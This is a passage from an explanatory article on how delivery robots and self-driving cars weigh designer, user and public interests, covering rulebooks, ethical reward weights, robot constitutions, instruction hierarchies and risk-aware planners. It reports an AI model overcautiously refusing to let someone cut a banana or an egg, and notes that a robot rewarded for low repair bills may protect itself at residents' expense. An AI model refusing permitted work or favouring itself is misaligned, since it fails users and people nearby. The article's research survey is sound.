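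A rulebook doesn't strictly forbid any outcome, because a car facing only terrible outcomes still has to pick one. A rulebook can therefore determine the robot's choice in the last row of the floors table. If each rule measures how far a party falls short of 8 points, the robot takes the cycle lane when society's rule ranks higher and the slow run when the designer's rule ranks higher.

The designer's interests can also enter a rulebook less visibly. The researchers tested their planner on a case where two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to brake in time. One of them is on the wrong side of the road. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority over avoiding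 those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. Liability law may support the second choice, and there is a case for not swerving into people who are driving properly. But that choice means a harder impact to avoid blame, which a manufacturer has more reason to want than the people in the cars do.

Rulebooks still use some weights. When nuTonomy's researchers merged two rules about changing lanes near a junction, they multiplied one rule's score by a constant and added it to the other, and changing the constant changed the path. If a strict ranking puts minimising the risk to people first, any reduction in risk, however small, justifies any delay, and the safest choice is not to drive at all. Counting only risk above some threshold fixes this, but again raises the question of where to set the floor.

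### Finding a large enough weight

A priority order can also be written as a single reward if the top party's weight is large enough. In this example, the designer is again left out and the residents come first. They prefer the cycle lane to their second choice by 3 points, and the customer's utilities never differ by more than 10, so any weight above 10/3 on the residents makes the cycle lane win. With the customer's actual utilities, any weight above 0.2 is enough.

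Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, give a general method for finding the threshold. Their robot has a reward for its own task, a penalty for breaking norms and a bonus for praiseworthy acts. They call a policy ethical if no other policy has a better total for either penalties or bonuses. They prove that if at least one such policy exists, some finite weight on the penalties and bonuses makes every optimal policy ethical, and the best at the task among the ethical ones. This holds because each unethical policy scores lower than an ethical one once the weight is high enough, and there are finitely many to consider, so the largest weight that any of them requires is enough for all.

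They illustrate this with a simulated robot whose way is blocked by rubbish. It earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each step before that. It earns a bonus of 10 for pushing the rubbish into a bin and a penalty of 10 for throwing it at another robot. Because later rewards count for less, the totals from the starting position are smaller:

| Policy | Task | Penalty | Bonus | Best when the weight is |
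|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other robot | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Move it without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

At a weight of 0.7, the bin policy scores 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27, the same as the middle policy, so at any higher weight the robot uses the bin. The algorithm saves work by computing only the policies that are best for some weight. It then finds the lowest weight at which the ethical policies score highest from every state the robot could be in.

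Checking every state can considerably raise the weight required. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the method to a simulation in which a robot with another job may have to rescue people who fall into water. The required weight was 0.53 when the robot always began in the same place and 3.56 when it could begin anywhere. A designer who tested only the usual starting place would have chosen a weight too low for unusual situations. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (2023), by the original three researchers, extends the approach to several robots that learn together with separate aims.

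The same idea can put floors for individual runs into one reward. The delivery robot's reward could be the user's utility minus a penalty $w$ for each floor of 5 that a run breaks. The fast run then scores $10 - w$, the cycle lane $8 - w$, the detour 5 and the slow run 0, so the detour scores highest whenever $w$ is above 5. Unlike in a weighted sum, points above 5 for the designer or the residents add nothing to this reward, so the cycle lane's 10 for the residents cannot make up for the designer's 0.

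Uncertainty makes the penalty harder to set. Suppose the detour has a 1% chance of breaking a floor and the slow run a 0.1% chance. A robot that must minimise expected violations has to take the slow run, so $w$ must be above 5/0.009, or about 556. The customer then loses 5 points to reduce the risk by 0.9 percentage points. Whether that is right depends on whether breaking the floor would startle a pedestrian or injure one.

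The theorem also assumes that the norms are written correctly and that one policy can satisfy both parts of the ethical reward. The second assumption fails if, for example, the robot can fetch help for an injured person only by crossing against a red light.

### Traffic law as a source of floors

Legislatures have already settled some of these questions for vehicles. A legal limit has the advantage that the company didn't choose it. Regulators can also enforce it against the wishes of both user and designer, as they did with Tesla's rolling-stop feature.

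Some recent laws set priorities as well as limits. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. The system must not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. This is a short rulebook that ranks people above property and deliberately leaves people unranked among themselves. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that would make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is closer to a floor, though "careful and competent" must be expressed as a number before a planner can use it, and the number could describe a whole fleet's record or a single trip.

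Turning ordinary traffic law into code is slow work. In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups, including one for rare cases, against scaring farm animals. Many laws also depend on judgement. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the weather, visibility and traffic, a limit that no sign displays.

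Laws have exceptions too, and drivers expect each other to use them. Most people would want a car to cross a solid double line to avoid hitting something, so a programmer who makes the line an absolute barrier has probably misunderstood the law's purpose. To handle local laws, Censi and colleagues propose an international rulebook with regional additions, but their guarantee covers only new rules added at the bottom. A new speed limit outside schools belongs near the top, so a change like that means checking the rulebook again.

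### Constitutions for robots

Language models allow a company to write rules in ordinary sentences and let the robot interpret them. The best-known rules of this kind are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story. A robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that causes harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. In the delivery example, if the fast run counts as harmful, the robot must take the cycle lane, which the customer prefers among the remaining options. The company's robot might be wrecked there, but under the Laws it must put obeying the customer before protecting itself.

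In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated longer rule sets from examples. Their program at Google DeepMind took a photograph of an ordinary room and used one model to suggest a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot, and another to draw it in. The first model then wrote desirable and undesirable instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. A further step looked for situations in which a rule gave the wrong answer, then amended the rule. For instance, Asimov's first law could stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended version refers to minimising harm.

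The researchers tested these constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of scenes and instructions, by comparing a model's verdicts with people's. In one condition, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution.

| Constitution | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to reverse good and bad |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
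| A short "good person" text, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The longest constitution had the best average, 84.3%, the paper's headline figure. In normal use it improved on having no constitution by only about four percentage points, and a much shorter text did slightly better. Its main benefit is that specific rules still work when the model's own judgement doesn't. The comparison in the right-hand column somewhat overstates the benefit of constitutions, because the model without one was asked whether an instruction was desirable, a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule. The constitution with the best average is also about 298,000 characters long, so few residents would ever read the robot's rules.

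The model sometimes applied a sensible rule absurdly. In a live demonstration, it refused to let someone cut a banana because the constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues note that some people would agree. They say constitutions need human review and local changes, and they did not intend theirs for uses that require safety guarantees.

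A robot also has to respect physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model that Google DeepMind tested on a later version of the benchmark in 2025 broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced that version, describes closing the remaining gaps as necessary to meet industrial safety standards.

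*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's July 2026 reasoning model is the company's safest yet at following safety constraints, and that it can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. But the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transportation. An undated company page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, adds that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A rule that a model usually follows is not a floor in the delivery table's sense, because a floor removes an option before the robot can choose it.

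### Whose instructions come first

General-purpose language models now control robots directly, and the companies that make these models publish rankings of whose instructions take priority. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's other rules, instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, the user's instructions, and default guidelines that context can override.

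For a delivery robot, OpenAI's "developer" would be the delivery company. The party that this article's table calls the designer therefore splits in two, and the model's maker ranks above the robot's. The customer ranks below both, and residents have no level. They depend on the root rules, which mostly forbid things such as direct physical harm and breaking the law, so society gets floors but no say in what the robot does above them. A passer-by who shouts "stop" would presumably have no authority either, because speech that a robot picks up from its surroundings counts as information, not instruction, unless the company has arranged otherwise.

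In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it deliberately doesn't have its models pursue that goal on their own, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for everyone. This reasoning is stronger for a chatbot than for a robot on a public pavement, where people who never agreed to use the product have to walk around it.

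Under the October 2025 edition, the model should do nothing when two root rules conflict. A chatbot can do that safely, but a robot that stops in a cycle lane can endanger the cyclist behind it. Rulebooks handle this case better because they rank bad outcomes instead of assuming that a harmless one is always available.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It has a few absolute prohibitions and gives Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and the users roughly decreasing levels of trust. The order isn't strict, though. A business can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against them, and Claude is supposed to weigh harm to outsiders when deciding whether to help. In terms of the delivery example, this is a weighted sum with a few floors and unstated weights.

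Neither document guarantees how a robot will behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow its document. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control of a two-armed robot and asked each model to do four dangerous tasks, 20 times per task. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll. The other tasks were putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver into a toaster and a lithium power bank into a pot of water, and no model refused any of these more than once in 20 attempts.

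The test gave the models a way to refuse, but it doesn't show whether they recognised the danger and obeyed anyway or failed to see it. The two failures need different remedies, because ranking safety higher helps only if the model notices that safety is at stake. Leet and colleagues protected the equipment with separate software between the model and the robot, rather than relying on the models. The software kept every command within the hardware's operating limits before the arms moved.

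## Tests in driving software

Planning software for a self-driving car compares possible paths by their cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and chooses the one with the lowest cost. In a conventional planner, the cost covers the passenger's journey and the car's own safety. Several research groups have added a term for the people outside the car and tested the result, almost always in simulation. None of their formulas has a term for the designer's interests, but in most of them the designer sets the weights.

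### Courtesy and self-regard

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, charged the car for the trouble it causes another driver:

$$C = C_{\text{car}} + \lambda\,\big(C_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{other}}^{\text{baseline}}\big).$$

The bracketed term is the increase in the other driver's cost over some baseline, and $\lambda$ is the weight on courtesy. Suppose merging in front of another driver has a cost of 1 for the car and 3 for the driver, while waiting has a cost of 3 for the car and 0 for the driver. The total cost is $1 + 3\lambda$ for merging and 3 for waiting, so the car waits if $\lambda$ is above two-thirds.

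In simulation, cars with a courtesy term in their reward function left more space when they merged in front of a human driver. The term also helped to explain how real drivers behaved in recorded motorway traffic. But someone has to decide what the other driver is entitled to, because that sets the baseline for measuring courtesy. It could be a road without the robot car, or a robot car that does all it can to help, and the same merge looks ruder against the second baseline.

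Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from social psychology that describes selfishness as an angle $\varphi$:

$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}.$$

At 0° a driver cares only about their own reward, at 45° about both equally, and at 90° only about the other person's. The angle $\varphi$ defines a weighted sum of the two rewards, in which the other person's weight is $\tan\varphi$ times the driver's own. In the delivery example without the designer, the robot switches to the cycle lane at a weight of 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 11°.

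The researchers mainly used the angle to predict how other people would drive. Their software estimated each driver's angle from that driver's behavior, which cut its errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25%. This helps a car predict which drivers will let it in, but it doesn't show what angle the car itself should have.

### How the Munich planner chooses a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner from the Technical University of Munich that covers every road user the car detects. It repeats four steps about ten times a second:

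1. It generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level available.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability is calculated from a neural network's predictions of where each road user will go and how uncertain those predictions are. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a formula fitted to American crash records. It rises with a person's sudden change in speed and is higher for people with no vehicle around them. By conservation of momentum, if a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes 15 times as much as the car's.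 The formula ignores property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

If any path stays within the maximum acceptable risk, the planner must choose one that does, weighing travel time and comfort as well as risk. If none does, it minimises risk alone. The limit therefore works like a floor, except that the planner, as with a rulebook, still picks a path when every path exceeds the limit.

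The risk part of the cost has four terms. In the corrected form that Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives in his doctoral thesis, it is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R,$$

where $n$ is the number of road users and

- $J_B$ is their average risk;
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two of them;
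- $J_M$ is the worst harm that any of them could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$;
- $J_R$ adds up each person's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility for it, from 0 to just under 1.

Geisslinger calls $J_M$ the maximin principle, but it differs from the welfare function of that name because it ignores probability.

Suppose a car wants to pass a cyclist while a truck approaches in the other lane. It can pass close to the cyclist or close to the truck. These invented risks are far higher than a real car should accept:

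| Risk to | Path close to the cyclist | Path close to the truck |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cyclist | 2% × 0.4 = 0.008 | 1% × 0.4 = 0.004 |
| Car's passenger | 0 | 1% × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| Truck driver | 0 | 1% × 0.1 = 0.001 |

With $\gamma$ at 10 and nobody at fault, the costs in thousandths are:

| Term | Path close to the cyclist | Path close to the truck |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average risk | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Average difference | 5.33 | 2.67 |
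| Worst harm | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| **Total, one-third weight on each** | **2.70** | **2.33** |
| **Total, weights 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35** | **2.09** | **2.43** |

With equal weights, the car moves towards the truck and its passenger takes on some of the cyclist's risk. But it drives close to the cyclist with the weights in the last row, which Geisslinger took from a survey.

The power $\gamma$ matters just as much, although it looks like a technical setting. Lowering it from 10 to 5 raises the worst-harm terms to 10.24 and 31.25, and the car then passes close to the cyclist even with equal weights. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.006 would rule out that path whatever the weights.

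The more responsible a person is for a possible collision, the less weight the planner gives to their risk. The planner works out where each road user could legally go, and treats someone as responsible for a possible collision outside that area. Motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because they bring more danger to the road. In the example with equal weights, the car goes back to passing close to the cyclist once the cyclist's share of responsibility exceeds about 0.84.

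The 2022 formula leaves out the division by $n$ in this term. With three road users, each person's risk has a weight of one-third in the average, so subtracting more than one-third of it would reward the car for putting that person in more danger. Geisslinger warns about this in the thesis and adds the division, which prevents it.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They compared the ethical setting with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignores risk. They left out responsibility, because the other road users in these scenarios follow fixed paths and never react to the car.

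In the 2022 tests, with equal weights, the car's own highest risks were similar under the ethical and selfish settings, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much higher risks under the selfish one. In the simulated crashes, however, harm to people outside the car was similar under both settings, which Geisslinger and colleagues attributed to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

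The thesis repeats the tests with the survey weights and also tries each principle alone. This table adds up the estimated harm from all the crashes:

| Setting | The car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other road users | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ethical mix | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Risk ignored | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
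| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Switching from the ethical to the selfish setting more than doubles the harm to pedestrians and cyclists and lowers the harm to the car by about 5%. Other road users, mostly in vehicles, also suffer less harm under the selfish setting. The ethical setting therefore shifts harm from pedestrians and cyclists to people in vehicles, including vehicles other than the self-driving car.

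I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact figures. One person's injuries can add as much as 1 to a total, so two severe crashes could explain the whole difference of 1.91 for pedestrians and cyclists. The much larger gap between the planners that include risk and the one that leaves it out is more convincing.

The mixture also adds little to minimising average risk alone, which gave the lowest total risk and protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well. Minimising only the worst harm did nearly as badly as ignoring risk, presumably because the car tried too hard to avoid severe but very unlikely crashes and accepted more likely ones.

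Setting a maximum acceptable risk reduced total harm more than the choice between selfish and ethical weights did. Across 2,000 scenarios, adding a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the ethical setting cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. With a stricter limit of 1 in a million, total harm was 12.73, possibly because traffic that can't react will drive into a car that slows down or stops. In one scenario, the car without a limit overtook a slow scooter on a country road despite heavy oncoming traffic. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, it stayed behind the scooter, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking.

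### When the principles pull apart

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the objection is that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose each other in certain situations.

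The criteria can conflict. In the worked example, average risk and worst harm favour the path near the cyclist, while equality favours the one near the truck. The thesis gives a more extreme example in which, judged by equality alone, it is better for two people to be certain to suffer the worst possible harm than for just one of them to run a 10% risk of a slight injury.

Geisslinger has some evidence on how often the choice of principle matters. He compared the paths selected under three principles (average risk, equality and worst harm) and measured how far apart they were two seconds ahead. The paths were usually close, but every pair of principles had scenarios in which the gap averaged more than 10 metres.

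Geisslinger and his co-authors don't seem to have published a direct reply. In his thesis, which he submitted two months after the criticism appeared, he gives such conflicts as the reason for using several principles, since each one alone sometimes gives an absurd answer. He also argues that philosophers look for internally consistent theories, while engineers try to improve on what exists.

That is a fair answer to the complaint about conflict, since a sum only needs weights when its terms conflict. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about context. Rawls proposed protecting the worst-off as a principle for the basic institutions of a society, where people live with their position for years. That doesn't mean a car should focus on the worst injury that might occur in the next two seconds, and the results for that principle alone suggest that it shouldn't.

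### Where the survey weights came from

The weights determine the choice when the principles conflict, so it matters how Geisslinger got them. He put nine questions online and used the answers of 247 people, about 80% of whom were men. Most participants were German and in their twenties. Each question described two options, with a probability and severity of harm for each of two unnamed people.

In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of harm 0.6 and leaves the second unharmed. Option B gives the first a 70% chance of harm 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of harm 1.0. The average risk per person is 0.24 in both options. Option A has the milder worst case and option B spreads the risk more evenly, so the answer shows which matters more to the participant.

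A mixture of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random, which is good evidence that the principles capture something about how people think. Participants put an average of 53.5% of the weight on average risk, 34.7% on worst harm and 11.7% on equality. But they differed widely, and Geisslinger describes the average as a compromise, not the social consensus he had hoped to find.

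The weights may not apply to real driving. The survey compared harms directly, without the power $\gamma$, and used probabilities of 20% or 80%. On a road the probabilities are tiny, and the planner uses $\gamma$ to bring the worst-harm term down to a size similar to the other terms. The effect of a participant's 35% weight for worst harm therefore depends on a setting that the participant never saw. Participants also gave the least weight to equality, without being told that this principle would protect pedestrians and cyclists best.

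### Learning to drive within a risk limit

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich risk measures to train a driving policy by trial and error. Their program, EthicAR, earns reward for making progress, keeping a suitable speed, driving smoothly and reaching its destination. Separately, it must keep its accumulated risk below a limit. A multiplier enforces this limit, much as one enforces a floor on an average.

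The limit provides much of the protection. The reward gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only those two terms, a policy that arrives on two trips and hits someone on three would earn 50 − 45 = 5 points, while a car that never set out would earn 0.

In the ethical mode, the risk cost combines average risk, equality and worst harm across all road users. In the selfish mode, it counts only the risk to the car. High risks were so rare in training that the program learned little from them at first, so Li and Okhrin had it revisit those moments more often. It trained on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, and they tested it on 75 others:

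| Limit on risk cost | Risk to the car, selfish | Risk to the car, ethical | Risk to others, selfish | Risk to others, ethical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

A comparison program with no risk cost scored 0.082 for the car and 0.398 for others, so even the selfish mode made the road safer for everyone. Avoiding a crash to protect the car also protects the people it would have hit.

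Li and Okhrin go further and conclude that considering others makes the car itself safer. That held at the two stricter limits, but at the loosest limit the selfish car had the lower risk. At the stricter limits, the ethical car may have been safer only because it had to drive more carefully overall. The ethical cost adds terms for inequality and worst harm, so the same limit of 0.6 is probably harder to satisfy in ethical mode. A fairer test would match the two modes on something like average speed and then compare their risks.

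The results also varied a lot between scenes. The lowest figure for others, 0.071, has a standard deviation of 0.074. When Li and Okhrin removed parts of the training method, the ethical mode sometimes put others at more risk than the selfish one, so a cost function designed to protect others doesn't help much if the program fails to learn it.

In one recorded scene, which resembles the worked example, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of traffic in the opposite lane. The program without a risk cost passes the cyclist with very little room, while EthicAR in ethical mode stays behind. During training, though, the risk calculation used the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took, with some noise added, so it had more information than a car that had to predict their movements would have.

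### Risk as the other driver sees it

A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may have measured the gap exactly and see little danger. The other driver, who had no idea it was there, would see a good deal. Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that estimates both views. It can minimise any of three costs:

- **self-regarding:** the average risk that the other road users pose to the car, given how unsure the car is of their movements;
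- **other-regarding:** the average risk that the car poses to them, given how unsure they are likely to be of its movements;
- **collective:** half the sum of the two.

In every case the planner also tries to follow its route at the intended speed. The collective cost is an equal-weight sum, which is an angle of 45° in Schwarting and colleagues' terms.

The researchers ran the planner on 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recorded traffic on an American motorway. They manually set the other road users' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate or high, and ran the other-regarding and collective versions at each level. With one self-regarding run, that made seven runs per scenario.

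Compared with the self-regarding version, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered each other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on the level of uncertainty. Each percentage is relative to that party's starting level, so one can't simply subtract them. But on the combined measure, the collective version did at least as well as the self-regarding one at every level of uncertainty.

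The collective car wasn't always timid. Where lanes merged, it sped up and took a narrow gap if other drivers could easily predict it. If they found it harder to predict, it slowed down and waited for a wider gap. At T-junctions it covered about 52 metres on average, almost the same as the self-regarding car.

The other-regarding version had the worst combined risk of the three. Compared with the collective version, it put the car in much more danger and did not consistently make others much safer. At T-junctions it even came closer to other road users. Its average centre-to-centre distance to the nearest one was 3.6 to 4.0 metres, compared with 4.1 to 4.2 metres for the collective version.

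Pure altruism seems to fail here partly because it discards the planner's uncertainty about where other drivers are going. Those drivers know their own plans, so when the planner calculates cost from their point of view, it treats its best guess about their movements as exact. A planner that minimises only this cost ignores the possibility that its guess is wrong. Taking that possibility into account would help protect the other drivers as well as the car, since a collision involves both. This is a feature of the model, and it doesn't show that a car should never put others first.

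Tolksdorf and colleagues' further argument that the Munich planner overlooks differences between road users' perspectives is only partly right. The planner ignores what other drivers can see, but it calculates harm separately for each person from their mass and protection. Its harm calculation is more detailed than that of the 2026 tests, which for technical reasons used nearly the same severity calculation from both points of view. The 2026 figures are also estimated risks, not crash counts, and the other vehicles again follow fixed paths.

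### Nobody asked the passengers

These planners include other people in the cost function without finding out what those people want. They reasonably assume that everyone wants less risk, but they count nothing else about the people outside the car. They ignore a cyclist's fright at a close but safe pass unless it coincides with a higher risk of injury, and they ignore the annoyance of a driver stuck behind a cautious robot. Sun and colleagues' courtesy term would cover some of this, since it penalizes inconvenience as well as danger.

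The researchers chose most of the weights themselves. Li and Okhrin treated all road users alike, and Tolksdorf and colleagues gave half the weight to the car's view and half to everyone else's. Geisslinger's survey is the exception, but he had participants judge unnamed people in abstract situations so that they would be impartial. He did not ask passengers, car makers or residents what they would accept for themselves. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that the parties involved, including policymakers and society, may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently, so asking them could well change the weights.

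We don't know whether passengers would accept 8% more risk to make others up to 22% safer. Bonnefon and colleagues asked only about certain death, and a small increase in an already small risk may bother people less. Passengers in Europe may not get the choice, because Geisslinger cites 2022 EU rules that forbid a fully automated vehicle from putting the lives of people inside it ahead of those outside. The rules exclude the selfish setting but leave most of the other weights open.

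Road tests would resolve some of the remaining questions. When the Technical University of Munich announced the planner in a press release, *Autonomous driving*, researchers had tested it only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. The tests in Geisslinger's thesis were still simulated, and Tolksdorf and colleagues mention no road trial in their 2026 discussion of the planner.

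Researchers would learn little about injuries from a trial with one car, because serious crashes are too rare. Geisslinger also found that the selfish and ethical settings usually produce paths so similar that an observer would hardly notice the difference in any one situation. But researchers could measure how much room the car leaves cyclists and how real drivers respond to it, which they cannot learn from fixed simulated traffic. They could also stop the cyclists afterwards and ask how it felt.

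## Whose preferences should count

Cyclists' answers about how a close pass felt will change a robot's reward only if someone has decided that those answers count. The society column in the delivery-robot table covers only residents, who like having the robot in the cycle lane (B). It leaves out cyclists who ride through the area but live elsewhere, and they might hate it.

Suppose these cyclists rate the cycle lane at 0, the slow pavement run (C) at 10 and the other two runs at 5. If they make up a tenth of society, society's average drops from 10 to 9 for the cycle lane and rises from 7 to 7.3 for the slow run. With equal weights on the three parties, the cycle lane then totals 17 and the slow run 17.3, so the robot takes the slow run. The route would change even if cyclists made up only 8% of society. No welfare function determines whether the company should survey them.

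### Who belongs to society

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes three decisions facing designers who want a machine to follow society's views: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum argues that designers must settle all three before the machine starts and cannot "let the AI figure it out", because the machine would need a list of people to poll before it could ask society who its members are. He compares this with women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with men voting to extend the vote to women.

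That history also suggests that the first decision need not be final, since women could vote on later changes to the rules. A delivery company could start with the residents and let them decide whether to add the cyclists. But residents who like having the robot in the cycle lane have a reason to vote no, so the choice of starting group matters. Baum gives that choice to designers, although a city that licenses the robots could make it instead.

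A default setting can also determine whose preferences count. If a self-driving car learns how fast to go from its occupants, the people who breathe its exhaust have no influence on its speed. Baum cites a study in which the way self-driving cars were programmed changed their energy efficiency per mile by 13%, which would add up over a large fleet.

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks that excluding children may do little harm as long as their parents have standing, because parents care how their children fare. This argument is weaker for a robot on a pavement, because a parent waiting for dinner may want the robot to go fast, while somebody else's child has to get out of its way. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that small children and animals may need dedicated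 representatives. For adults, they point to elections, vote delegation and methods for choosing citizens' assemblies. A sample of the city's adults would include some of the cyclists that a survey of one street misses.

Nobody can survey future people. One could count them through living people's concern for them, but measurements of that concern vary widely. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people discounted the future at rates from −6% to infinity. If these are yearly rates, a harm 50 years away counts 22 times as much as the same harm today at −6%, 23% as much at 3%, and not at all at an infinite rate. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that concern for descendants probably fades with distance, and concludes that counting future people in their own right is better. A single dinner delivery hardly affects future people, but replacing a row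 of trees with a robot lane would.

How a designer measures preferences can change the result for living people too. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, while one that follows her view of how she ought to drive will save energy. A designer could argue that either method finds her true view, so the choice of method largely determines how the car drives.

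Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could also change society's values in order to change what a machine does. In the extreme case, Baum notes, they could alter who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide. A milder example would be a delivery company running an advertising campaign to make residents fonder of fast robots. A strategyproof rule would not prevent this, because the residents would report their new preferences honestly. Baum proposes working out which kinds of influence are acceptable and then setting up institutions to counter the others, though advertising would be a hard case.

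### Party or trustee?

A trustee decides for other people's benefit and gets no extra say. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". On this view, the delivery-robot table should not have a designer's column. The company's engineers could still answer the survey, but only as residents.

One argument for treating the designer as a party is that the company pays for wrecked robots and is responsible for injuries. A reward that ignores these costs could put the company out of business, which would not help its customers. The company's business results may also carry information about other people's preferences. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggests that the reward for software that tags photographs on a social network might include advertising revenue,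 success in hiring staff and bad publicity. When Google's software tagged black people as gorillas, the mistake probably hurt the company on all these measures, even though no engineer had written a rule against it.

This works only for harms that cost the company money. A resident who never orders dinner can't punish the company by ordering elsewhere. The same paper also contains an argument for giving a company's results less weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe economic research on why it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their pupils' test scores, because paying for scores encourages teachers to neglect whatever the tests don't measure. Repair bills, like test scores, are easy to measure, but a resident's fright is not, so a robot with a strong reward for low repair bills may protect itself even when that frightens residents.

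If the designer is a trustee, its column in the delivery example gets a weight of 0. The cycle lane then scores 18, the fast run (A) and the detour (D) score 10 each, and the slow run scores 7. If the designer is an equal party, the cycle lane leads by only one point.

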